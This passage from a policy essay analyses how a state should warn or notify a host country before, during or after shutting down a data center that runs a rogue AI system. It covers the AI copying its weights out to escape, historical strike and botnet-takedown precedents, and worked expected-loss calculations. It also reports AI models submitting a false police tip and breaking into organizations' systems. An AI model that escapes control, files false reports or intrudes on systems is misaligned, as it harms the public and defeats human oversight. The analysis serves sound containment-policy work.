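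The third option is to ask the host to act before it has heard the whole case. The ambassador, or an official whom the host can call back on a known number, asks it to cut the building's outside connections immediately. That person explains in one sentence that computers there are attacking hospitals abroad, and promises the full evidence within the hour.

After Glowing Symphony began, Cyber Command considered a related proposal to pass target information to allied partners so that they could act themselves, according to its slides (U.S. Cyber Command, 2016). C4ISRNET's *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020) explains that partners may have better access or fewer legal restrictions. The slides do not settle whether the partners' own checks would be enough to stop them from interfering with American operations. In the example, the partner would be the host state,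 which has legal authority and access to the building.

### Why isolating first shrinks the dilemma

Before the building is isolated, the details that would reassure the host could also help the AI system escape. Once the host has cut the building's cables, a leak matters much less because the system has no connection through which to send its weights. The host can then read the evidence, question the developer and consult its lawyers.

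The host is also unlikely to mistake the outage for an attack, because its own people caused it. It doesn't have to trust the acting state much, since nobody has erased anything and the host can reconnect the building if the evidence is poor. If the attacks on the hospitals continue, the acting state probably has the wrong building, and the customers have lost a few hours of service. The acting state could offer to pay for those hours in advance.

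A host that isn't an ally may still refuse to disconnect its tax office after only a phone call. But the US officials and analysts in RAND's exercise thought that isolating possibly compromised data centers made sense whoever the attacker was, which suggests that a government might agree before it has all the facts. The host could also agree more easily if the technicians could isolate only the tenth of the building that the AI system uses. The acting state would then have to reveal more, and would have to be sure that the system had not spread to the rest of the building.

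Isolating the servers has to be faster than copying the weights, which might take from about a minute to several hours. While the host makes its calls, the acting state can protect itself by watching the traffic and being ready to switch off the servers itself. If the weights begin to leave, it can do so without waiting for the host, then explain why.

#### When it fails

The approach fails if the host state itself operates the AI system. If a ministry runs the system, the request goes to the party that may want to save it, and the acting state has in effect given a full warning. A state-owned company raises the same problem if the officials who receive the request are also responsible for the company's losses.

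A limited warning can also fail if isolating the data center depends on the operator's staff. A technician who gets a strange order from the government will probably ask a manager, who may email the developer. The host might avoid this by having telecommunications carriers cut the building's links, since their engineers don't need to know what is inside. But a large data center may have several carriers, and it may also have private cables to other sites or a mobile connection that nobody thinks to mention. A partial cut would warn the AI system while leaving it a way out.

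Isolation also does not affect copies of the model that are already elsewhere, or stop the host from keeping the weights after the danger has passed. An acting state that wants to deny the model to every government has therefore only postponed its dispute with the host over the weights.

### Signs of a leak

Once anyone has received a warning, the acting state should watch for signs that it has leaked. A European sanctions case offers a well-documented analogy. In May 2025 the European Union was about to sanction Stark Industries Solutions, a web-hosting company that it accused of enabling Russian cyberattacks. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) reconstructs what the company did:

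- April 13: most of the transfers of its Russian network addresses to another company took place.
- May 8: a Moldovan news service reported, from a leaked EU document, that the owners were on the sanctions list.
- May 13: a new company name appeared in the registry of European internet addresses.
- May 16: Recorded Future's analysts saw that Stark's network number now belonged to the new entity.
- May 20: the EU announced the sanctions.

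The services carried on with little disruption, and Recorded Future judged the sanctions largely ineffective. The analysts noticed the transfer four days before the announcement, so an EU official watching the registry could have known the target was preparing. But the company had begun moving almost a month before the press report. It may have had an earlier tip or simply expected sanctions. Signs of preparation therefore don't prove that a particular warning leaked.

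The company's move was mostly a change of ownership on paper, as KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) also describes. The authorities got a second chance a year later, in May 2026, when the Dutch arrested the co-owners of two hosting companies that had taken over the infrastructure (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026) and seized 800 servers (The Next Web, *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe*). An acting state that let model weights escape might never get a second chance.

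In the example, the first place to look for signs of a leak is the traffic from the machines that hold the weights. Other signs would be new administrator accounts in the management software, passwords changed outside working hours, a backup that starts a day early, or a sudden order for servers at another cloud company. If someone closes the hidden access, the host may have learned the method, though a routine software update could also close it. A journalist's call to the embassy would be stronger evidence of a leak.

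Many of these signs have innocent causes, and a helpful host would produce some of them. For example, technicians arriving at night may be there to isolate the building. The acting state should therefore record several days of normal activity before it warns anyone. It should also ask what the host plans to do, so that its analysts know which changes to expect.

The acting state should also decide beforehand what would make it act early, because it may have only minutes. The simplest response is to switch off the servers immediately and call the host at the same time. If the signs are weaker, it can ask the host to isolate the building, or have cloud providers in its own country freeze the accounts that the AI system might use. If a copy of the system has probably already left, keeping the site secret does little good, and the acting state should warn the countries where the copy might run.

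If the ambassador gives the host until Wednesday night, acting earlier could look like a broken promise. The ambassador should therefore explain on Tuesday that the acting state will wait only as long as the weights stay where they are. This may sound like a threat, but it gives the host a good reason to tell few people. If the acting state loses its hidden access, it will need someone who can have the cables cut within minutes, which will be easier to arrange if it warned that person on Tuesday.

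## Telling the host during or after the operation

If even a limited advance warning seems too risky, the acting state can call the host as the servers go down. That is too late to get the host's help with the shutdown itself, but the call can still keep the host from misreading the operation and stop the data center's technicians from restarting the machines.

### How much lead time is safe

Simultaneous notice has to come too late for anyone to move the AI system, but early enough for the host to know what it is seeing. The longest safe warning is the time a leak would take to reach the system plus the time the system needs to copy its weights. Suppose news of a call to a minister would take at least ten minutes to reach the system through the ministry and the data-center company. Copying a terabyte at 10 gigabits per second takes another 13 minutes, so a call 20 minutes ahead would be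 just about safe. If the system can listen to the minister's calls, that ten-minute delay is gone, and with a 100-gigabit link almost any warning would then be too early.

How late the acting state can call depends on when the host first notices something. Radar crews may see a missile long before it lands, so the call has to come before impact. A cyber operation is usually invisible until the servers stop, and may look like a fault for some time afterwards, so the acting state can call a minute after switching them off and still reach the host before it has drawn any conclusions. The two best-known military precedents involve missiles, the harder case.

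### Missiles over Pakistan, August 1998

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. On August 20, US Navy ships in the Arabian Sea fired cruise missiles at camps near Khost, Afghanistan, where American intelligence expected Osama bin Laden to meet other leaders. The missiles had to cross Pakistan. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons that May, and a Pakistani radar crew might have taken the missiles for an Indian attack.

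Samuel Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, testified in 2004 about why Washington had given Pakistan no advance notice of the missile strike. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he said the US "didn't trust the Pakistani army to not be penetrated", because it had close ties to the Taliban, who were sheltering bin Laden. Instead, General Joseph Ralston, the second-highest officer in the US military, had dinner with Pakistan's army chief, General Jehangir Karamat, and told him about the missiles as they approached Pakistani airspace. According to the 9/11 Commission, the purpose of Ralston's trip was to assure Karamat that the missiles were not Indian.

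A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about 880 kilometers an hour, and the camps lay roughly 900 kilometers from Pakistan's coast, so Karamat probably knew about an hour before the missiles landed. In an hour, someone could telephone a camp and the people there could drive away. For them, this was closer to short advance notice than to notice during the operation. The seating may have protected the operation, because Karamat was across the table from an American general who would have noticed if Karamat had left to make a call.

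The missiles killed 20 to 30 people in the camps but no terrorist leader. The Commission reports that the CIA's director concluded after a review that they had probably missed bin Laden by a few hours. Officials in Washington speculated that a Pakistani had tipped him off. Berger doubted this because the strike had apparently also killed several Pakistani intelligence officers, whom Pakistan's government would have pulled out if it had known about the strike. But an official who wanted to help the Taliban might not have known about those officers. The timing is better evidence. If bin Laden left hours before the strike, what Ralston said at dinner can't have been the reason, though someone might have guessed the plan from other signs, perhaps including Ralston's visit.

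Pakistan did not treat the missiles as an Indian attack. Nobody knows what its radar crews would have done without the message, but sending a general was a small burden given the risk. To calm Karamat, Ralston only had to tell him that the missiles were not India's.

An acting state could copy this arrangement. Its ambassador, or preferably an official the host already trusts, could be meeting with the head of the host's cyber agency when the shutdown happens. The meeting needs an ordinary reason, because an urgent request to meet at a specific time would itself be a warning.

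### The Shayrat strike, April 2017

In the second case, the US warned a state other than the host. On April 4, 2017, a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Syria. US intelligence concluded that the aircraft used in the attack had come from Shayrat, a Syrian air base where Russian troops were also present. Two days after the attack, the US fired 59 cruise missiles at the base. According to a statement by the U.S. Department of War, then called the Department of Defense, the US warned Russia beforehand over a "deconfliction line", which the two militaries already used to avoid accidental clashes.

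Reuters' *US informed Russia ahead of cruise missile strikes on Syria base* (2017) reports that American and Russian officers had "multiple" conversations on the Thursday of the strike, so Russia had less than a day's notice. The missiles avoided the parts of the base where the Americans believed the Russians were. TIME quotes Secretary of State Rex Tillerson saying the US "sought no approval from Moscow", and President Trump did not speak to President Putin. Keeping the matter between officers informed Russia without giving it an opening to negotiate.

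The warning gave Russia time to move its people, but Russia could also have passed it on to Syria, which might then have flown aircraft out. Washington could accept that risk because it wanted to deter another chemical attack, and nobody could move the base's shelters or fuel stores in a few hours. An acting state that needs to stop an AI system can't accept the same risk, because the weights are the most valuable thing in the building and the easiest to move.

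Shayrat is more useful as a precedent for protecting third parties. In the example, the data center may serve a hospital or an embassy from a fourth country. The acting state could spare the servers they use, if it can identify them, and tell that country's government about the operation as it begins. That government may still object. Russia called the Shayrat strike an aggression and announced the next day that it was suspending the agreement that set up the deconfliction line.

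### Police takedowns, where the hosts act together

Police forces have avoided most of the problem by having the hosts carry out the operation themselves. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to hijacked computers. According to *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a press release from Eurojust, the European Union's agency for judicial cooperation, Emotet ran on several hundred servers around the world. Its operators gave the servers different functions, partly to help the network survive takedowns.

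To take down the Emotet botnet, each foreign police force replaced the malicious software on servers in its own jurisdiction with a file the police had written, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Infected computers downloaded the file in an update the criminals had already scheduled, and the file cut those computers off from the botnet's operators. No police force had to enter a server on another state's territory without permission.

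Many more countries hosted part of the network than joined the operation. FBI attachés told authorities in more than 50 countries that companies there were hosting hundreds of internet addresses that Emotet had compromised. The Justice Department doesn't say whether they did this before or after the takedown. Either way, a few host countries helped plan the operation, while most only learned what they had to clean up. An acting state could divide hosts similarly if an AI system's weights were in two countries but its traffic passed through rented servers in thirty.

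Operation Endgame, a series of takedowns that began in May 2024, has made this kind of cooperation fairly routine. The May 2025 round took down more than 300 servers in four days, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). In June 2026 the authorities neutralized another 326. In the latest round, announced on November 12, 2026, nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 internet domains, according to Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026).

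The host states had full advance notice of the June 2026 round, though the criminals got no warning. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that all the relevant authorities met beforehand to plan the round and kept a shared channel open during the week of the operation. Officials in at least eight countries therefore knew what was coming, and the police still reached hundreds of servers. This suggests that partners who work together regularly can keep a secret, though police forces have less reason to publicize a round that a leak has spoiled.

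They may also limit who knows about each target. The Dutch police statement on the November round, *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026), names five partner countries for the investigation of Gootloader, one of the three malware kits. Those five do not include Bulgaria, Moldova or Poland, which Otto lists among the nine countries in the round.

Operation Endgame is a weaker model for speed. Each round is an "action week", which would be far too long for an AI system that might notice the first site going down. At least parts of an operation can be timed more closely. Microsoft called its share of the June round, which disrupted more than 200 control servers, a "simultaneous" takedown, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers*.

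### TrickBot and the danger of hitting one site first

If an operation disables only part of a network, the network's operators may try to rebuild it, as those behind the TrickBot botnet did in 2020. That October, Microsoft and its partners began cutting off the servers that controlled the botnet. They identified 69 servers and disabled 62, according to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020). The operators then tried to bring 59 new servers online, and Microsoft disabled 58 of them. By October 18, Microsoft had taken down 120 of the 128 servers it knew of.

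When the operators set up a new server, Microsoft could find it, identify the hosting company, work out the legal basis and have it disabled in less than three hours. One hosting company acted within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft. The operators spent so much effort on rebuilding that they seemed to have little left for new attacks. Diverting them from such attacks was the main aim in the weeks before the US election.

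But the operators rebuilt on servers outside the United States, according to the security company Duo, and the botnet still had servers in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan. Over the following 11 months, Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 new victims. TrickBot was the most common malware they saw in three of the months from May to September 2021.

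Emotet was quiet for much longer, but it came back too. In April 2021 the police used their control of its servers to uninstall it from infected computers everywhere, yet the botnet returned almost ten months after the takedown, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. TrickBot, which had survived an incomplete takedown of its own, helped Emotet return. Ladutska and colleagues saw computers infected with TrickBot begin installing Emotet on November 15, 2021.

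The comparison favors acting everywhere at once, but it is imperfect. Besides striking Emotet in many places at once, the police took over its servers and removed it from victims' machines. Endgame's targets also recover. The authorities hit StealC, a program that steals passwords, in June 2026 and had to dismantle another 102 servers tied to it in November.

The lesson about timing probably applies more strongly to AI. A botnet's operators have to rent new servers and connect them to the hijacked computers before they regain any control. An AI system that detects the shutdown of one of its sites could send its weights out from another within minutes, so a response time of three hours would be too slow. If the system runs at several sites, the acting state should therefore wait until it can disable all of them at once, unless waiting would allow too much harm.

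Waiting depends on willing hosts. The countries in Endgame had agreed in advance, but a rival might refuse to join or might use the plan to obtain the model. Suppose the AI system runs in two allied countries and one rival country. The acting state could plan with the allies, let them switch off their own sites, and use its hidden access to disable the third while calling the rival's leader. Without that access, shutting down the two allied sites would alert the system at the third, so the acting state would have to approach the rival first.

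### The call itself

Calling at the right minute takes preparation. A head of government may be asleep or on a plane, so the acting state needs a backup contact and an interpreter on the line. The recipient also has to believe the caller. A stranger who rings a ministry during an outage to claim responsibility sounds like a criminal, so the recipient again needs a known number to call back. Wording that states have agreed on beforehand, such as a Protective Action Statement, would save more time.

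The state carrying out the operation should contact at least two parties in the host country, because the people who could retaliate are different from those who would restart the servers. While the ambassador speaks to the head of government, someone else should ask the host's cyber emergency team or the data-center company to leave the affected machines off.

A state may also have its own forces to protect. Ralston could tell Karamat about missiles in flight because Pakistan had little chance of stopping them and they carried no Americans. Helicopters are easier to stop and have people on board, and when the United States flew soldiers into Pakistan 13 years later, it didn't tell Pakistan until they had left.

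### The raid on bin Laden's house

In the early hours of May 2, 2011, US special forces flew from Afghanistan to the Pakistani town of Abbottabad and killed Osama bin Laden. The US had not warned Pakistan. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, said afterwards that the Pakistanis might have alerted the target, which was also the fear Berger described about 1998. American officials later said they had found no evidence that Pakistan's leaders knew where bin Laden was, but they could not have been sure of that before the raid.

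John Brennan, then the White House's counterterrorism adviser, told reporters that the United States contacted Pakistan only after all its people and aircraft had left Pakistani airspace. By then one of the helicopters had crashed at the house, and Pakistan was scrambling aircraft in response to an incident it did not yet understand. Brennan was thankful that the two sides had not clashed. The United States had accepted the danger of a fight with a nuclear-armed country because contacting Pakistan earlier would have put the soldiers at risk.

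The relationship, already poor, suffered badly. Pakistan's foreign ministry objected that the United States had acted without authorization and said the raid must not become a precedent. Parliament condemned it, the army sent home many of the American soldiers training its forces, and the authorities arrested Shakil Afridi, a doctor who had helped the CIA look for bin Laden. In July, Washington held back about $800 million in military aid. Relations worsened further that November, when a NATO air strike killed 24 Pakistani soldiers on the border and Pakistan closed the alliance's supply routes for seven months.

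The missing notice explains only part of this. A CIA contractor had shot two men dead in Lahore in January, and American drone strikes had angered Pakistanis for years. Much of the anger in May was about foreign soldiers operating near the country's main military academy, and a phone call an hour earlier would not have prevented it. The raid shows that a state can act without warning, explain itself within hours and avoid a military clash, but may lose cooperation for a year or more as a result.

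Switching off a tenth of a data center is a small intrusion compared with the raid. But the United States had a target whom almost everyone recognized as an enemy. An acting state will have to persuade the host that the AI system was dangerous, quite possibly after the system has stopped producing evidence of what it was doing.

### Reporting self-defense to the Security Council

Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defense to report its measures to the Security Council "immediately". The United States did this on the day of the 1998 strikes. The acting state owes this duty to the Council, but its letter becomes a public document, so the host will read it too.

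In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state's failure to report its use of force to the UN Security Council may be one sign that the state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defense. Judge Stephen Schwebel, who dissented, argued that failing to report could not deprive a state of its right to defend itself. James Green's 2015 study *The Article 51 Reporting Requirement for Self-Defense Actions* also treats reporting as a separate duty. A state that doesn't report breaches that duty, but its otherwise lawful use of force remains lawful.

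Compliance has improved since that judgment. Christine Gray, in her textbook *International Law and the Use of Force*, finds that states used to report irregularly but then became much more careful, with some sending repeated letters during a single conflict. However, this evidence covers only what states were willing to acknowledge, since a state that keeps an operation secret is unlikely to write to the Council about it.

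For AI infrastructure, the duty matters mainly when the operation is a physical strike. A state planning one should have the letter ready beforehand and privately give the host the same account it gives the Council in public.

### An AI company's late notice

The closest AI case is small and involves a company and a police department instead of two states. On July 18, 2026, an AI model made by Anthropic submitted a false homicide tip to a website run by the Philadelphia police (Wilson, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, 2026). The model wrote on the form that it might have information about the case (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). A filter marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives (Police1, *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, 2026).

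Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on October 7, which was 81 days after it was submitted, and said it would publish a report two days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The police objected even though the tip had done almost no harm and they seem to have learned of its origin from the company, which also promised a full explanation. A host whose tax office had gone down would have a much stronger complaint, and it would probably count the delay from the day of the event, regardless of when the other side finished its review.

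Anthropic had moved faster in July, after it found that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. Anthropic says it identified the incidents on Friday, July 24, and notified the organizations the following Monday. Neither the company nor its targets had noticed the intrusions before that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Victims can therefore learn of an intrusion late even when the responsible party notifies them soon after discovering it.

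A company that reports an AI incident late can say it did not know about it sooner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report AI incidents begin only when a company knows about one, and that finding out can be expensive. A state that deliberately disables a data center knows from the start, so if it waits 81 days to tell the host, the host will conclude that it chose to wait.

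### What a late notice should contain

A host that is told afterwards has lost its chance to object, so it will want more detail than a host that was warned. The acting state also has less reason to withhold detail, because the location and timing are no longer secret.

| What to state | In the example |
|---|---|
| Who acted | The acting state's government, with a named official whom the host can call back |
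| Why | The AI system was breaking into hospitals and banks, and its developer could not stop it |
| The evidence | Traffic records that the host's engineers can compare with their own |
| The exact scope | Which servers went down and when, what the operation changed or erased, and any damage beyond the target |
| Remaining access | Whether the acting state can still get into the management software |
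| Restoring service | Which machines are safe to restart, and which must stay off and disconnected |

The conversation should start with the last row. If the technicians restart the wrong rack while the ambassador is still explaining the legal basis, the AI system may be running again before the meeting ends. Such instructions should go straight to engineers. After the Emotet takedown, the authorities sent information for cleaning up victims' systems through the worldwide network of computer emergency response teams, according to Eurojust's 2021 press release.

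The Justice Department's statement on Emotet is also a good model for describing scope. The department said that the action reached only what the criminals had installed, not the information of the computers' owners and users. It also admitted that the police file did not remove other malware that Emotet had already let in. An acting state should be equally frank, including about accidental damage such as taking down the tax office along with the AI system, because the host will find out anyway.

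Remaining access is the hardest item to disclose. The acting state may want to keep its access to the management software in case somebody restarts the system. It may also be using the same weakness in data centers elsewhere, in which case revealing it would mean losing access to those too. But if the host's engineers find the entry point after the ambassador has denied it exists, the host will doubt the rest of the notice too, including the warning about which machines to leave off.

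Saying nothing about whether it still has access is a little better for the acting state than denying it, though the host will assume the worst. A more promising option is to offer to close the access at an agreed time, after the host has disconnected the machines that hold the weights and the acting state's experts have confirmed the disconnection. Each side then has something to gain by waiting. If the acting state can't describe the weakness, it can still tell the host which software to replace.

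The acting state may also need to deliver its evidence in stages. Within minutes, it can tell the host who carried out the operation, why, and which machines to leave alone. It can send the records the next day, after removing anything that would expose an intelligence source. The first message should clearly mark what the acting state is still checking, because a later correction will look like a changed story.

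### Telling the host before it finds out

A late notice is more useful if it arrives before the host has an explanation of its own. The acting state can then offer facts that the host's engineers will later find for themselves, such as the time of the shutdown, the account used to carry it out and the racks it affected. Each match makes the rest of the explanation more believable. Once the engineers have found the intruder, they already know these facts, and the explanation sounds like an excuse.

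A host that discovers the operation before being told may also have already expelled a neighbor's diplomats or accused someone in public, and leaders find it hard to withdraw an accusation that turns out to be wrong. In the Abbottabad raid, the time between discovery and explanation was short, but Pakistan still had aircraft in the air before it had an explanation.

The acting state therefore has a deadline that it can't know exactly. In the example, a call within a few minutes of the outage at the tax office is almost certainly early enough. If the shutdown affects only the tenth of the building that the AI system uses, the acting state could perhaps wait until the afternoon, but it would gain little by waiting unless other copies are still running.

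Even where the law on urgent countermeasures excuses a state from announcing the operation beforehand, it gives no reason to stay silent afterwards. The state has a better reason to hold back details if it is still hunting for other copies of the AI. It may then want to keep the evidence vague for a few days, and it can tell the host that it is doing so.

### Whether silence lets the host save face

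Some people would advise the acting state never to admit to the operation. A government that learns of a foreign operation on its soil may feel obliged to respond, especially once its public knows. If nobody claims the shutdown, the host can call it a technical fault and avoid responding.

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Syria. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that American intelligence identified as a nearly finished nuclear reactor. Israel officially said nothing until 2018. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, cleared the site and did not strike back. Many analysts believe Israel's silence made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. This seems likely, but Syria was also much weaker than Israel and had its own reasons to hide a reactor.

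But Assad knew that Israel had bombed the building. If anything helped him, it was that Israel did not boast about it in public. The case supports keeping an operation out of the newspapers, but not leaving the host to guess who was responsible.

The acting state can tell the host privately and let the host decide what to announce. The host can call the outage a hardware failure if it prefers, and the acting state can decline to comment. This works only for operations that few people have seen. It also does not work for a strike in self-defense, because the acting state would have to report the strike to the Security Council.

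A leader who receives private notice can no longer honestly deny knowing about the operation. If the notice later leaks, the public will learn about the foreign operation and the leader's silence at the same time. Some leaders might therefore prefer not to be told.

Other leaders want the operation made public quickly. In his memoir *A Promised Land*, Barack Obama recalls that after the Abbottabad raid Pakistan's army chief, General Ashfaq Parvez Kayani, asked the Americans to go public as soon as possible. Kayani needed to explain to Pakistanis what had happened in their country that night, and because a helicopter had crashed, no one could pretend that nothing had happened. The acting state can't tell from outside which kind of leader it is dealing with, so during the private call it should ask what the host would like said in public, and when.

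## Comparing the options in a worked example

An acting state that has estimated the downsides of silence and of a warning still has to compare them, which it can do with a short calculation. The values below are invented, and readers can replace them with their own.

### The calculation

The host may misread the operation and retaliate, or a copy of the AI system may survive elsewhere. Multiplying the chance of each outcome by the harm it would do, and adding the results, gives the expected loss:

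expected loss = q × M + r × E

Here q is the chance that the host misreads the operation and retaliates, and M is the resulting harm. The chance that the AI system survives elsewhere is r, and E is the harm the surviving copy would do. Only the ratio of M to E affects the ranking of the options, so both can start at 100.

With advance notice, r depends on how the host responds. If c is the chance that the host helps, then:

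r = c × (survival if the host helps) + (1 − c) × (survival if the warning leaks)

| Option | q | r | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.10 | 0.30 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
| Simultaneous notice | 0.05 | 0.30 | 5 + 30 = 35 |
| Advance notice | 0.03 | 0.10 with help, 0.80 after a leak | 3 + 80 − 70c = 83 − 70c |

Silence and simultaneous notice have the same r because a call made as the servers go down comes too late for anyone to move the system. The loss from advance notice is 13 if the host is certain to help and 83 if it is certain not to. Advance notice is better than silence when c is above 0.61 (43 ÷ 70) and better than simultaneous notice when c is above 0.69 (48 ÷ 70).

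These thresholds move a lot when one of the other values changes:

| Change to the example | Advance notice beats silence if c is above | Advance notice beats simultaneous notice if c is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Survival after a leak is 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Survival without a warning is 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Survival without a warning is 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| M is 500 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

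An acting state that can almost certainly stop the system alone should therefore warn only a host it trusts almost completely. A state whose operation may well fail has less to lose by asking for help. States probably overrate their chances of success, since nobody can fully rehearse a secret operation on someone else's servers. Holmes (2020) argues in *Article Review 145* that secret weapons similarly tend to underperform if their users never practice in realistic conditions.

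If E is so large that M hardly matters, both thresholds approach 0.71. The choice then depends almost entirely on whether a warning makes the system more or less likely to survive.

### An ally and a rival

Suppose an ally has a 0.9 chance of helping and a rival a 0.3 chance.

| | Silence | Simultaneous notice | Advance notice to the ally | Advance notice to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 100 | 40 | 35 | 20 | 62 |
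| M = 500 | 80 | 55 | 32 | 74 |

The acting state should warn the ally in both cases. With M at 100, warning the rival in advance is the worst option by a wide margin. With M at 500, warning the rival in advance is better than not telling it, but simultaneous notice is still best. Advance notice to the rival becomes better than silence when M reaches about 410, but better than simultaneous notice only at about 1,450. The simultaneous phone call already halves the chance of misreading, so warning earlier can reduce it only a little more.

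The higher value of M is plausible for a nuclear-armed rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so a strike by one on the other's data centers could start a nuclear war. It also warns that miscalculation could be especially likely in a crisis, when leaders must decide quickly while handling huge streams of AI-generated data. The paper is about states that attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The acting state in this example has a narrower aim, but the rival may not believe that when its servers have just failed.

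According to the same paper, many policymakers will probably dismiss such dangers as science fiction, which may make preventive war less likely. The drawback for the acting state is that a host that doesn't take rogue AI seriously is also unlikely to send technicians.

The example is too simple in at least two ways that matter for a rival. It gives the ally and the rival the same q, although an ally would probably be slower to retaliate. It also assumes that a host that doesn't help will leak the warning, when it may do nothing. Suppose the rival has a 0.3 chance of helping, a 0.4 chance of leaking and a 0.3 chance of doing neither, and that survival stays at 0.30 if it does neither. The loss from advance notice then falls from 62 to 47 when M is 100, and from 74 to 59 when M is 500. Simultaneous notice is still better, but by only 4 points when M is 500.

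### If the alarm is false

The acting state may also disable the wrong machines, or a system that is actually under control. This risk adds a third term, f × F, where f is the chance of disabling something harmless and F is the harm from doing so.

Suppose the alarm has a 10 percent chance of being false, and F is 50. Under silence or simultaneous notice, nobody can object in time, so the false-alarm term adds 5. With advance notice, the host or the operator might correct the mistake in 60 percent of cases, which lowers f to 0.04 and adds 2. The expected losses become 45, 40 and 85 − 70c, and the thresholds fall to 0.57 and 0.64. Strictly, the survival term should also shrink by a tenth, because a false alarm means there is no dangerous system to escape. That lowers the thresholds to 0.56 and 0.63.

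The possibility of a false alarm therefore favors advance notice. The effect is small when the operation only pauses some servers, but much larger when the acting state can't undo the damage. If F is 500, as it might be for a missile strike, the loss is 90 with silence, 85 with simultaneous notice and 103 − 70c with advance notice. (These figures leave out the small adjustment to the survival term.) With advance notice to the rival, the loss is 82, the lowest of the three, even with M at 100.

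How large f should be depends on how early the state acts. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) treats a developer's loss of control as enough for immediate escalation. A state that also disables servers at that stage, before anyone has confirmed harm, will be wrong more often than one that waits. The state that acts early may not know who is behind the attacks, like the players in Smith and colleagues' exercise.

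A correction can also be wrong. The developer might persuade the acting state to call off a justified operation, and the system would then survive, so the state should raise its estimate of r under advance notice.

### What keeping the method secret is worth

Simultaneous notice beats silence in every version so far. The remaining advantage of silence is that the acting state doesn't have to admit it could get into the data center. If the admission leads the host's engineers to find and close the hidden access, the acting state loses access it might need again. Silence becomes the better choice if this expected loss is more than 5 points in the first example, or more than 25 points with M at 500.

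#### Axelrod and Iliev on timing

Part of the access's value depends on how long it will keep working. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model a state that has a way into a target's computers and must decide when to use it. They define Stealth (S) as the chance that the access still works in the next period if the state uses it now, and Persistence (P) as the chance that it still works if the state waits. The stakes vary from year to year, and the state acts only when they reach a threshold T. The value of the access is:

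V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Here s is the current stakes, G(T) is the average gain when the state uses the access, and w is a discount on future gains, set at 0.9. In the main illustration, the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. With P at 0.8 and S at 0.4, the state does best by using the access when the stakes are 3 or more, and the access is worth 5.77. If S falls to 0.1, the value of the access drops to 4.29. If S rises to 0.8, the state does best by using it every time.

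If the acting state told the host how it got in, it would mainly lose Stealth. The drop from 5.77 to 4.29, about a quarter, roughly indicates how much it could lose, but the figures can't be used directly in the expected-loss calculation because the two scales differ.

Lower Persistence favors a shorter lead time. In the example, Persistence is probably low because the AI system is a skilled intruder and might find the hidden access at any moment. Waiting from Tuesday to Thursday therefore carries a risk even if nothing leaks.

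In Axelrod and Iliev's example of impatience, China abruptly halted its exports of rare-earth materials in September 2010 after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. China controlled 97 percent of the world's exports of these materials, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same pressure again. Similarly, a state that reveals its access to widely used management software over a minor incident may no longer have that access when a serious one occurs.

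The theory fits the AI case only partly. It assumes one opponent who both suffers the attack and repairs the weakness. In the example, the AI system is the opponent and the data-center company does the repairs, so the acting state may care what the company thinks of it. Axelrod and Iliev apply their concepts to four cases without putting numbers into the formula, and they say users most need a better way to estimate the gains and losses.

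One of those cases is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. It avoided detection for 17 months before its code escaped and became public. Axelrod and Iliev suspect that its designers gave too little weight to the harm of breaking a precedent against industrial sabotage by cyberattack, because they hadn't expected the escape. An acting state that chooses silence might likewise overlook the harm of being found out, and should include it in the comparison.

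#### Green and Long on concealing and revealing

Some military capabilities bring no political benefit while they are secret but stop working once the other side understands them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a machine built to retaliate automatically deters no one because it is secret. They advise concealing a capability that is unique and cheap to counter, and revealing one that is replaceable and slow to counter.

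In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States developed a program called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command. It kept the program secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Washington released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying. This disclosure was less risky because the ability to intercept such low-level traffic was hardly unique, and changing the whole communications system would have been expensive.

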